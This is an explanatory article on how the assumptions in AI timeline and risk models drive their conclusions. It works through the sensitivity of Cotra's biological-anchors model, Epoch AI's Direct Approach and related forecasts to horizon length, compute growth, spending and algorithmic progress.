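# Which assumptions drive the conclusions of AI timeline and risk models

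## How do quantitative models of AI timelines and risk turn assumptions into conclusions?

Quantitative models of AI timelines and risk use equations to estimate when very capable artificial intelligence will arrive, how likely it is to cause a catastrophe, and how much a society should give up to prevent one. Because nobody can observe these quantities in advance, modellers split each question into smaller ones, answer some from measurement and others from guesswork, and combine the answers with a formula. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec compared the growing speed of computers with an estimate of the brain's speed and expected human-level AI in 2010. By 1999 he expected it in 2040, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation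 RAND, observes that such models now shape expectations in research, industry and government.

A timeline model produces a date or, more often, a range of dates with a probability for each. Under its default settings, the *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, which the research group Epoch AI released in 2023, gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2025, 50% by 2029 and 90% by 2084. Transformative AI means AI with an impact at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. Other models forecast narrower milestones, such as an AI that could replace the whole coding staff of a leading AI company, and the choice of milestone can change the date more than any equation does. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, AI researchers' median year was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

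Catastrophe models often calculate a probability by listing the steps that would all have to happen, estimating the chance of each given the ones before it, and multiplying. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) applied the same method to the arrival of AI and got the figure in their title. There is no standard procedure for catastrophe, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) traces existing estimates to theoretical argument and expert judgement, since there are no past cases to count. Two estimates may also disagree because they concern different things. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists differing assumptions about misuse, safeguards and recovery among the causes of disagreement.

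Cost-benefit models calculate how much is worth spending to reduce a risk, or how much risk is worth accepting. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from a value of life that implies paying $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head, to avoid a 1% risk of death. If the danger falls within the next two decades, this justifies spending about 5% of GDP a year, provided the spending works. In most versions of the paper's fuller model, the benefits justify at least 1% a year. In lecture slides, Jones (2025) instead asks what risk of extinction the gains from AI would justify. The answer is 33% under one assumption about how quickly extra consumption loses its value and 2% or less under others.

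Catastrophe models feed into cost-benefit models through an identity that *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* writes as E[L] = P(E) × E[L | E]. Expected loss equals the probability of the event times the average loss if it happens. Calculating it requires both factors, and the second depends on what counts as a loss.

### Numbers and forms

A *parameter* is a number that a model takes as input, such as the yearly growth in the computation used to train leading language models. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts that growth at a factor of five per year since 2020.

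A *free parameter* is a number that the analyst has to set by judgement because the available data do not determine it. The Direct Approach model, for instance, depends on how much more text a human judge must read than an ideal judge to tell an AI's writing from a person's. Epoch AI set this ratio by polling its own staff. The poll gave a median of 53, with a 15th percentile near 10 and an 85th percentile of 290.

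A *structural assumption* is about which equations a model uses and which factors it leaves out. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) forecasts the time horizon, which is the length of task (in human working time) that an AI completes at a given success rate. Its equations rule out AI research accelerating itself through better software alone, without more computing power, so halving the growth of computing power halves the growth of the time horizon. In one illustrative slowdown, the first AI to complete month-long tasks at a 50% success rate arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. A reader who thinks software could become the main driver of progress would have to change the model's equations, because changing its numbers cannot represent that view.

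Changing a model's structure can move its forecast more than new data does. When the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rebuilt its timeline model in 2025, its median date for full coding automation moved three to five years later. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* attributes most of the shift to modeling differently how AI speeds up AI research, and less of it to new observations.

### Counting in factors of ten

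Many timeline models are based on computing power. Modellers measure training compute in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication. *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, a 2021 essay on forecasting, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP. A summary by Epoch AI gives about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for xAI's Grok 4, the largest training run it lists.

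Numbers like these are easier to handle in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, because multiplication becomes addition. GPT-3 and Grok 4 are between three and four orders of magnitude apart. Fivefold growth is about 0.7 orders of magnitude, because 10 to the power 0.7 is about 5.

Better algorithms and data also let developers get more out of each operation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines effective compute as training compute multiplied by this gain in efficiency. If new methods reach the same capability with a tenth of the operations, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP has an effective compute of 10²⁷ FLOP relative to the old methods.

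Even using this unit requires assuming that an improvement is worth the same factor at every scale, which may not be true. Epoch AI describes experiments that compared the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer's advantage grew from 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Some of what looks like yearly progress in methods could therefore be a result of larger training runs.

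### The simplest timeline model

With effective compute as the yardstick, a forecast needs only two parameters:

years to arrival = gap in orders of magnitude ÷ orders of magnitude gained per year

The gap is the difference, in orders of magnitude, between the effective compute of today's largest training run and the amount the target would require. *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* used a gap of 12, comparing GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP with a requirement of roughly 10³⁵. That requirement is the median in the biological-anchors model, a 2020 forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that took the human brain as its reference point. A gap of 12 takes 24 years to close if effective compute grows by 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, and 12 years if it grows by 1.0.

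Now suppose the requirement is wrong by a factor of a thousand, which is three orders of magnitude.

| Gap (orders of magnitude) | Years at 0.5 a year | Years at 1.0 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 18 | 9 |
| 12 | 24 | 12 |
| 15 | 30 | 15 |

A thousandfold error in the compute requirement moves the forecast date by six years if compute grows tenfold every two years, and by three years if it grows tenfold every year. The choice between those growth rates matters more in this example, moving the date by 12 years, because the gap between current and required compute is 12 orders of magnitude. With a gap of 6 orders of magnitude, it would move the date by only six years. How much one assumption matters therefore depends on the others, and two forecasters can reasonably disagree about whether the compute requirement is worth arguing over simply because one expects faster growth.

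Changing one assumption can also shift a larger model's forecast by years. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the builders of the AI Futures model, normally uses a superexponential curve for the time horizon, meaning one that grows faster than any fixed doubling time allows. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that switching to a plain exponential moved full coding automation five years later, to 2034. When the plain exponential used the shorter doubling time of about four months seen in recent systems, the result was 2030. Kokotajlo was not sure that the other settings should stay fixed when the curve changed, which is a fair concern about any test that changes one input at a time.

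The structure of the two-parameter formula assumes that growth never slows as money or chips run short, that AI does not speed up its own development, and that reaching the forecast level of AI requires only enough effective compute.

### From one date to many

The calculation so far uses *point estimates*, which are single best guesses. For example, Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, estimates that AI able to perform all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to perform a fifth of them. A *distribution* instead assigns probabilities to a range of values. Epoch AI's best guess is that software efficiency improves tenfold each year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The *median* of a distribution is the value with half the probability on each side, such as 2029 in the Direct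 Approach forecast.

Suppose an analyst puts distributions into the formula, with the gap equally likely to be 9 or 15 and the growth rate equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.0. Dividing the midpoint of the gap, 12, by the midpoint of the growth rate, 0.75, gives 16 years. The four possible combinations give 9, 15, 18 and 30 years, with a median of 16.5 and an average of 18. The results are skewed toward longer waits because lowering the growth rate lengthens the wait more than raising it by the same amount shortens it.

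*Monte Carlo simulation* is the same exercise with a computer drawing the inputs at random, which it can do thousands of times. In the Direct Approach model, each run draws values for spending, hardware, algorithms and the compute requirement, and the probability of transformative AI by a given year is the share of runs in which available effective compute exceeds the requirement. The model's results are even more skewed, with the 10% date four years before the median and the 90% date 55 years after it. This is partly because Epoch AI capped spending and algorithmic progress, so a run that reaches those caps early can take a very long time to exceed the compute requirement.

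Such a distribution covers only the uncertainty that the modeller put in. Eli Lifland, another builder of the AI Futures model, moved its median for full coding automation by hand from late 2030 to mid-2032, mostly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for data shortages. Progress then turned out to be faster than the model had predicted. In August 2026, even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7 in November. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimated in November that AI was providing that speedup, and concluded that AI able to replace all human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Lifland and his colleagues suspected that some of the model's parameters or equations were wrong but could not yet determine which.

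### Influence and support

Critics of these models often confuse whether an input matters to the output with whether its value has good evidence behind it. Pointing out that a modeller guessed a number is not by itself an objection to the conclusion, because the conclusion may barely depend on that number. Nor does good evidence for a number show that it is unimportant.

Effective compute grows through both added training compute and better software. An order of magnitude from either counts the same in the formula, but the growth rate of training compute is better supported by evidence. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold a year for training compute. If the gap is 12 orders of magnitude and software progress is tenfold a year, moving from the bottom of that interval to the top shortens the wait only from 7.5 years to 6.7. If training compute instead grows fivefold a year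 and software progress ranges from twofold to fiftyfold, the wait falls from 12 years to 5. The range for software is wide because developers often do not disclose how much compute they used, and benchmarks become too easy before they can show a long trend.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) forecasts when coding will be fully automated. It uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies, and assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady pace. Kokotajlo's inputs were an uplift of 2 at the time of the forecast, an uplift of 20 at full coding automation, and a doubling time of five months. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

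The largest disagreement is over today's uplift, which changes the result far more than the required level does. The required level seems uncertain because nobody has seen full coding automation, but raising it from 20 to 32, the median that the full AI Futures model implies, adds less than four months. For today's uplift, Kokotajlo treated 1.04, from a cautious study by the evaluation organisation METR, as something like a lower bound, while staff at the AI company Anthropic reported an average of 4 in an internal survey. With the other two inputs unchanged, an uplift of 1.04 gives 44 months and an uplift of 4 gives 13.

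Thomas Kwa tested more systematically which assumptions matter in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). Kwa replaced the 33 parameters of the AI Futures model with eight and called the assumptions behind them "basically educated guesses". Only two moved the predicted date much: how quickly software improvements become harder to find, and how much capability has to rise before AI can automate more of the research. The relative weight of labour and computing power in research had little effect because both inputs were growing fast, even though Kwa let labour's share vary almost threefold.

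Kwa objected that changing one parameter in the larger model could move its predicted date for full coding automation from 2028 to 2049. That parameter governs whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. METR's note expresses doubt that time horizon is defined well enough to estimate the parameter precisely.

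## How much does horizon length move a biological-anchors forecast?

The requirement of roughly 10³⁵ FLOP in the simple timeline formula comes from Ajeya Cotra's biological-anchors model. Cotra's best guess using the model was a 50% chance of transformative AI by about 2050. Of the model's inputs, Cotra was least sure of effective horizon length, which is roughly how much experience an AI system needs before anyone can tell whether a change to it helped. Cotra thought anything from one second to several years was plausible. People who later changed the model's compute requirement reported that the median date moved by anywhere from almost nothing to twenty years.

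Cotra told the podcast AXRP (2021) that the forecast's target was a single trained model, like GPT-3 but general enough that many widely used copies would transform the world. This is narrower than transformative AI in general, since a collection of cheaper, specialised systems might have the same effect sooner.

As in the Direct Approach model, the forecast compares the compute needed for training with the compute that some developer would be able and willing to pay for in a given year. Cotra estimated the requirement for 2020 methods and assumed it would fall as algorithms improved.

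### Six guesses at the requirement

Nobody had trained a transformative model, so Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, describes six comparisons with biology, called anchors. Cotra gives each anchor a weight, which is the probability that it is roughly right about the minimum compute needed to train such a model. Some anchors depend on the number of network parameters, which are the values inside a neural network that training adjusts, not forecast inputs such as a growth rate.

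| Anchor | Basis | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32, adjusted upward | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | Roughly brain-sized network, feedback within seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-like computation, with as many network parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium-horizon network | Roughly brain-sized network, feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
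| Long-horizon network | Roughly brain-sized network, feedback within months or years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All computation in animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | not estimated | 10% |

Cotra calculated the lifetime and evolution anchors by multiplying a rate of computation by a length of time. For the lifetime anchor, Cotra multiplied the brain's estimated 10¹⁵ FLOP per second by the billion seconds in 32 years, which gives 10²⁴ FLOP, and then added three orders of magnitude, partly because machines need far more data than people do. Cotra also gave less weight to amounts of compute that companies could already afford, which raised the median to 10²⁸. For the evolution anchor, Cotra multiplied 10¹⁶ seconds by 10²⁵ FLOP per second, the combined output of about 10²¹ creatures that each compute about as much as a nematode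 worm. Cotra assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century if it needed more compute than the evolution anchor.

The half of the model that projects how much computation will be affordable uses three trends, which Epoch AI summarises. The price of computation halves every 2.5 years until it has fallen by six orders of magnitude. Spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest country. Better algorithms halve the requirement every two to three years, up to a limit that differs between anchors. If algorithms take 2.5 years to halve it, the three trends together amount to 1.3 doublings of effective computation a year, or about 0.4 orders of magnitude. A requirement ten times higher therefore delays the forecast date by about two and a half years, and by more once the trends start to reach their limits.

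### The formula for the neural-network anchors

The three neural-network anchors have 65% of the weight between them and share one formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

- F is the computation that the trained model performs per subjective second. As Epoch AI explains, a subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second, which is three or four words for a language model. Cotra's central value was 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times the estimate for the brain.
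- P is the number of network parameters, centred on 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly below the number of synapses in a human brain.
- K and α are constants that convert the size of a network into the number of training samples it needs. Cotra estimated them from experience with existing networks. With α at its central value of 0.8, a network ten times larger needs 10^0.8, or about 6.3, times as many samples.
- H is the effective horizon length, in subjective seconds per sample.

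K·P^α is the number of samples. Multiplying it by H gives seconds of experience, and multiplying those seconds by F gives operations.

Cotra's worked example is a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person can. With P at 3 × 10⁹, K at 1,700 and α at 0.8, the model needs about 6.5 × 10¹⁰ samples. If each sample is an hour of play, H is 3,600. With F at 10¹¹, multiplying F, H and the number of samples gives about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which Cotra priced at $200 million. The cost is proportional to H, so it would fall to a little over $3 million if a minute of play were enough to judge a change to the model, and rise to nearly $5 billion if it took a full day.

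The requirement is proportional to horizon length (H), so doubling H doubles it. A tenfold increase in model size raises the requirement more than a tenfold increase in H, because a network with ten times the F usually has ten times the P as well, and together they raise the requirement about 63-fold. But Cotra wrote that H "is currently my biggest source of uncertainty" and divided it, somewhat arbitrarily, into three ranges of equal width, with every order of magnitude equally likely within each range.

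| Horizon | Range of H | Median H | Median requirement (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | about 32 seconds | 10³¹ |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 12 days | about 8.8 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ |
| Long | 12 days to 32 years | about 1 year | 10³⁸ |

The median horizon grows about a thousandfold from one row to the next. The reported requirements grow about 3,000-fold, presumably because Cotra rounded them.

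### Seconds or years?

Effective horizon length is how much data a model must process, on average, before it is clear whether a small change made the model better or worse. This is Cotra's definition, as quoted in the AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon*. A model that learns to predict the next word gets feedback almost immediately, while one that learns to run a company might wait years for it. Noisy feedback and rare but important situations also lengthen the horizon. METR's time horizon is a different quantity that describes finished AIs rather than their training, although the AI Futures Project later used it for a similar purpose, to set the compute requirement in its own model.

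Cotra's argument for a long horizon starts from how inefficiently machines learn. AlphaStar, an AI that plays the video game StarCraft, trained on 400,000 subjective years of play, whereas professional players train for a few years. A transformative model would probably have to learn new jobs or fields of research about as efficiently as a person, and Cotra doubted that researchers could write such a learning method by hand. It would have to emerge from training, a process called meta-learning. Animals seem to have acquired their learning method through evolution, by selection over generations that lasted months or years. If it takes about that long to see which of two similar models learns better, then the horizon length, H, is also months or years.

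Cotra treated this as a "naive" default and listed several ways around it. People can reward behaviour that they expect to pay off later, as adults do when they approve of children brushing their teeth. Models might learn short steps of reasoning and chain them together. Some long-range skills may be simple enough to learn from few samples. OpenAI's Dota system used a horizon of about two minutes, although a typical game lasts about 20. It still played strongly, largely because its fast combat made up for mediocre strategy.

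Rohin Shah, who summarised the model for the *Alignment Newsletter*, gave another reason in the discussion under Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020). Even if a scientist needs a year of 40-hour weeks to produce the equivalent of one data point, that is only 2,000 hours, or about 7 million seconds. This is near the bottom of the long-horizon range, and Shah considered it a large overestimate.

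Shah also hoped that developers could do most of the training on short-horizon prediction and only the last part on the long task. Shah checked this roughly against published results on how well learning transfers from text to computer code. For a task with a horizon ten million times longer than that of the initial training, Shah estimated that this approach would cut compute by only a little over a factor of ten. At Cotra's growth rates, that would bring the forecast forward by about three years, whereas removing the full factor of ten million would bring it forward by about 18. Shah called the calculation "super bogus" because nobody knew whether the transfer results would hold for such different tasks and such large models. Even so, it suggests that a training run can consist mostly of short samples and still require a lot of compute.

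Any realistic task mixes horizons, and a few samples with very long horizons can dominate the average. If 1% of the training data has a one-year horizon, the average horizon is at least 3.65 days. Cotra also sketched a mixture that depends on a single number, q. A fraction q of the data has the shortest horizon, the same fraction of the remainder has the next shortest, and so on. A high q represents the view that skills learned over short periods transfer well to longer ones.

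With q at 0.2, the effective horizon is about 4.4 years. With q at 0.8, it is about 15 minutes. Both figures follow if the horizons rise in factors of ten from one second to a billion seconds and the longest one takes all the data that is left:

H = q × [1 + 10(1 − q) + … + 10⁸(1 − q)⁸] + 10⁹(1 − q)⁹

At q = 0.8, only about one sample in two million has the longest horizon, yet those samples contribute 512 of the 921 seconds in the average. At q = 0.2, 13% of the samples have it, and they account for nearly all of the 4.4-year average. The average is 25 days at q = 0.5 and nine seconds at q = 0.9.

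Lowering q from 0.8 to 0.2 raises the compute requirement about 150,000-fold, which delays the date by roughly 13 years. Cotra gave no preferred value for q and was very uncertain whether this picture of mixed horizons was right. Probably no measurement in 2020 could have settled the matter.

### From horizons to dates

The short-horizon and long-horizon medians are each about 3.5 orders of magnitude from the medium-horizon one. At 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, each gap shifts the forecast by about nine years, without accounting for any ceilings.

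Shah's own test gave a similar result. Putting all the weight on the short-horizon anchor moved the median in Shah's version of the model about ten years earlier, to 2041. Shah took this to mean that horizon length was not making a huge difference, while granting that ten years is substantial. Daniel Kokotajlo then reported that the same change in another version gave a median of 2031. Both had adjusted some of the other inputs, by amounts that neither thought large. Those adjustments put the two medians ten years apart, a gap as big as the effect Shah was testing, and Kokotajlo wondered whether they mattered more than expected.

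Scott Alexander found an even smaller effect in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). The anchor Alexander considers most plausible is a model the size of a human brain with a horizon of hours to days. He writes that dropping all the others barely changes the Bio Anchors estimates, because the highest and lowest anchors cancel out.

The effects cancel because Cotra puts equal weight on each side of the medium-horizon anchor. The lifetime, short-horizon and genome anchors together have 35% of the weight, as do the long-horizon anchor, the evolution anchor and the "none of these" case. The median therefore falls in the middle of the medium-horizon anchor, and removing both sides leaves it there.

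Even a one-sided shift in the weights can have little effect. If each anchor were a single point at its median, moving all 15 percentage points from the long horizon to the short one would put the halfway point on the boundary between the genome and medium-horizon anchors. The median requirement would then drop by at most an order of magnitude, or two and a half years. In the actual model, the anchors are broad and overlap because each allows for much smaller and much larger networks. Cotra noted in the discussion of the *Draft report on AI timelines* that this smooths the result considerably.

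Kokotajlo kept Cotra's other inputs but replaced her whole distribution of compute requirements with one that seemed more reasonable to him, which gave a median of about 2030. Cotra assumed that a dollar bought 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020 and that the largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025. Under her assumptions, developers in 2030 could afford the equivalent of roughly 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. A median of 2030 therefore implies a typical requirement about a hundredth of even the short-horizon median.

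| Change to the requirements distribution | Effect on its centre | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| None (Cotra's best guess) | about 10³⁵ FLOP | about 2050 |
| Keep only the medium-horizon anchor (Alexander) | almost none | about the same |
| Put all weight on the short horizon (Shah) | about 3.5 orders of magnitude lower | 2041 |
| Replace the distribution (Kokotajlo) | roughly 6 orders of magnitude lower | about 2030 |

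The findings are compatible because adding or removing weight evenly around the centre of a distribution doesn't change the median date, even if the outer anchors look odd. Moving the centre by a factor of ten changes the median date by about two and a half years. Kokotajlo pointed out that a sufficiently extreme distribution can also push that date arbitrarily far into the future.

Astral Codex Ten also argues that horizon length can be ignored because the differences between the horizon anchors are small compared with the twelve orders of magnitude the model has to cross. That seems too strong, since the short-horizon and long-horizon medians are seven orders of magnitude apart. The argument is more convincing if effective compute grows quickly. At the roughly tenfold yearly growth that Alexander cites for recent years, crossing seven orders of magnitude takes about seven years instead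 of 18.

Cotra's own conservative and aggressive forecasts cover a wider span than any of these tests of horizon length alone.

| | Conservative | Best guess | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median year | about 2090 | about 2050 | about 2040 |
| Chance by 2036 | 2% | 18% | 45% |
| Chance by 2100 | 60% | 80% | 90% |

The lifetime and short-horizon anchors together have 50% of the weight in the aggressive case, against 25% in the best guess. Both alternative cases change other inputs too, so horizon length explains only part of the spread. The aggressive case falls ten years before the best guess, while the other falls forty years after it. The ceilings probably contribute to this asymmetry, because once spending has nearly stopped growing and hardware prices have nearly stopped falling, each further tenfold increase in the compute requirement takes much longer to meet.

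### Where the centre belongs

The cancellation works around any centre, so it doesn't help in choosing one. Kokotajlo and Cotra argued about that choice in the discussion of the *Draft report on AI timelines*, starting with how to treat the evidence from existing AI. Cotra had ruled out requirements at or below the compute used for AlphaStar, about 10²³ FLOP, and partly discounted those up to 10²⁷. She reasoned that if so little compute were enough, some company would already have built a transformative model or at least earned a great deal from a lesser one. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's.

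Kokotajlo thought it unfair to apply such evidence only at the low end. He argued that the deep-learning boom was smaller than one would expect if transformative AI were one order of magnitude away, but much bigger than if it were fifteen away. Cotra replied that the weights already reflected this, because the long-horizon and evolution anchors had less weight than the short- and medium-horizon ones. That reasonably supports the direction of the adjustment but doesn't establish its size, which both of them were setting by judgement.

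Kokotajlo noted that GPT-3 was already impressive with about a thousandth as many parameters as the brain has synapses, so a brain-sized model trained for the equivalent of 30 years might be enough. Cotra found this unlikely but not crazy, and suggested expressing this view by putting more weight on the lifetime anchor. For someone who believed that a larger GPT would be transformative, Cotra suggested putting more weight on short horizons and narrowing their range, for example to 0.1 to 30 seconds. Narrowing the range cuts the median horizon from 32 seconds to under 2, which brings the forecast date forward by about another three years.

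Shah and Kokotajlo disagreed about what H describes. Kokotajlo read it as the average length of a sample during training, and so thought that the human brain, which updates constantly, has a horizon of about a second. Shah took H to be a property of the task. A system that summarises documents and one that works as a personal assistant might share most of their training, yet they should have different forecast dates, and H was the only input that could represent the difference. A long initial phase of word prediction makes H short almost automatically on Kokotajlo's reading, but on Shah's one still has to ask how much that phase helps with the final task.

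Their weights were closer than this suggests. Kokotajlo gave the short, medium and long horizons 50%, 20% and 10%. Shah gave them 30%, 40% and 10%, and Cotra gave them 20%, 30% and 15%. But putting 50% on the short horizon and any weight on the lifetime anchor moves the median out of the medium range, while Shah's weights leave it there.

Later progress has not clearly settled the value of H. Astral Codex Ten treats the horizon of seconds as refuted, because AIs can already do most tasks that take people seconds, yet they are not transformative. That tests Cotra's horizon with METR's kind. But an AI that trained mainly on short samples and then managed tasks lasting hours would be evidence that short-horizon training generalises, one of Cotra's reasons for expecting a lower H.

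Cotra has since moved toward shorter horizons. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra 2022) put the chance of transformative AI at 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. The median was about 2040, which had been the aggressive case two years earlier. The main reasons for the shorter timeline include the potential for short-horizon training, a lower bar for what counts as transformative, and surprisingly fast progress in AI.

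## How much do growth rates in spending, hardware and algorithms move the date?

Cotra's model combines a compute requirement with forecasts of spending, hardware and algorithms. Replacing those forecasts with one set of alternatives moves the median date from 2050 to about 2090.

### Tournament forecasts in Cotra's model

The later date comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters, who have unusually accurate records, and 89 experts on catastrophic risks. Some of the tournament's questions resembled inputs to Cotra's model. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) replaced those inputs with the superforecasters' median answers and kept Cotra's compute requirement.

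| | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ in 2025 | 7 × 10¹⁷ in 2024 |
| Years for the price of computation to halve | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Years for that cost to double | 2.5 | 8.4 |
| Years for algorithms to halve the requirement | 2 to 3.5 | 1.6 |
| Chance of enough compute by 2050 | 46% | 20% |
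| Median year | about 2050 | about 2090 |

Spending growth changed the date most, followed by the price of computation. The median date ranged from about 2065 to after 2100 when the inputs were set to the ends of the superforecasters' 90% intervals.

The superforecasters expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, but this did little to bring the date forward, probably because Cotra's model limits how far algorithms can reduce the compute requirement. Before that limit, the three trends together give about 1.2 doublings of effective compute a year with Cotra's inputs and 1.0 with the superforecasters'. After it, only spending and hardware contribute, and the rates fall to 0.8 and 0.36 respectively. The superforecasters also started with about 150 times less compute, which accounts for roughly seven of the 40 years at their initial growth rate.

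Several of the superforecasters' answers were wrong within a year. By 2023, a dollar bought more computation than they or Cotra had forecast for 2024 or 2025, and Epoch AI estimated that the largest training run had cost $60 million. The superforecasters' growth rates for spending and hardware imply that training compute rises by 29% a year, whereas Epoch AI has measured fivefold growth since 2020. Their rates are averages up to 2050, so a long stagnation could still bring actual growth closer to them, but so far they have been too low. Cotra's forecasts for spending and hardware were much better, and Astral Codex Ten credits her with more or less predicting the boom in data-centre construction.

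The spending forecasts differed partly because of method. Many tournament forecasters multiplied current costs by a modest factor, and some thought those costs had stayed near $10 million for years, whereas Cotra worked backwards from what a company might pay for a transformative model. The tournament also closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The superforecasters were more sceptical than the 2090 median suggests. With their inputs, Cotra's model gives about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but when the organisers asked them directly, their median answer was 3.75%. The survey used a demanding definition of transformative AI, a year in which world output grows by more than 15%, but they also gave only a 13% chance to AI that could fully substitute for human labour by 2070. Most of their disagreement with Cotra must therefore be about the compute requirement or the structure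 of the model, neither of which Hadshar changed.

### The Direct Approach

Epoch AI's Direct Approach derives its compute requirement from a scaling law instead of biology. This formula relates the size of a training run to how well the resulting model predicts text. *Now THIS is forecasting*, a guide to the method by the research group Convergence Analysis, explains how Epoch AI gets from this formula to a date.

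Suppose a judge must decide whether an AI or a human wrote a scientific text. The better the AI imitates human writing, the more text the judge needs to be 90% sure. If the judge needs more text than a typical scientific paper contains, Epoch AI assumes that the AI is as good at science as a human scientist and therefore transformative. This gives an upper bound on what transformative AI requires, since an AI might transform the world without imitating scientists that well.

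The scaling law, which DeepMind published in 2022 after training more than 400 language models, has the form

prediction error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of network parameters, D is the amount of training text, and E is the error that no model can remove. The other two terms measure how far the AI is from imitating human text perfectly. Halving their sum roughly doubles the amount of text that an ideal judge needs. Epoch AI then multiplies this amount by the slowdown factor for human judges, the number that it set by polling its staff.

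DeepMind estimated α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. If developers divide compute optimally between N and D, the removable error is proportional to compute raised to the power −αβ/(α + β), or about −0.154. Fooling a judge for ten times as long therefore takes about three million times as much compute (10^(1/0.154)).

This explains why Convergence Analysis found large effects from seemingly small changes. The middle column below applies the same formula to its tests.

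| Change to the Direct Approach | Approximate rise in the requirement | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 2033 |
| Slowdown factor of 5 to 100, instead of 6.6 to 433 | 2.5 orders of magnitude | 2039 |
| AI must fool the judge for ten times as long | 6.5 orders of magnitude | 2057 |
| Slowdown factor of 2 to 5 | 8 orders of magnitude | 2076 |

Raising the training requirement by 2.5 orders of magnitude delayed the median by six years. Raising it by another 1.5 delayed the median by nineteen more, because by then spending and algorithms are close to their caps. Lowering the requirement had little effect, because the model excludes requirements that existing training runs have already met.

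The scaling law is also uncertain. Epoch AI reconstructed DeepMind's data from a published graph and got a better fit with β at 0.37. Convergence Analysis put the corrected law into a separate version of the model, which moved the median from 2054 to 2044.

Hadshar also put the tournament's forecasts into the Direct Approach, this time changing only growth rates and current spending.

| | Epoch AI's defaults | Superforecasters | Experts |
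|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $60 million | $35 million | $60 million |
| Yearly growth in spending | 34% to 91% | 6% to 11% | 6% to 20% |
| Algorithmic progress, orders of magnitude a year | 0.21 to 0.65 | 0.09 to 0.20 | 0.15 to 0.23 |
| Chance of transformative AI by 2050 | 70% | 38% | 49% |
| Median year | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |

Spending growth was again the most influential input, with algorithmic progress a close second. In both exercises, the superforecasters expected better algorithms to halve the compute requirement every 1.6 years, or about 0.19 orders of magnitude a year. That is faster than Cotra assumed and slower than Epoch AI assumed, so the same forecast brought the date forward in Cotra's model and pushed it back in Epoch AI's.

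The default median also varies between reports, from 2029 in Epoch AI's to 2033 in Convergence Analysis's and 2036 in Hadshar's. Random sampling explains some of this. Epoch AI may also have changed its settings, since Hadshar lists the default range for algorithmic progress as 0.21 to 0.65 in one place and 0.35 to 0.75 in another. The shifts within each set of tests are more informative than the exact years.

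### When AI speeds up its own development

Both models treat growth as something that happens to AI from outside. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, lets AI change its own growth rate. His Full Takeoff Model repeats four steps:

1. Multiply spending on the largest training run, computation per dollar and software quality to get effective compute.
2. Convert effective compute into the share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily automate, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020.
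3. Add the work of AIs on those tasks to the work of people, which raises economic output and speeds up research on chips and algorithms.
4. Use the extra output and research to update spending, hardware and software.

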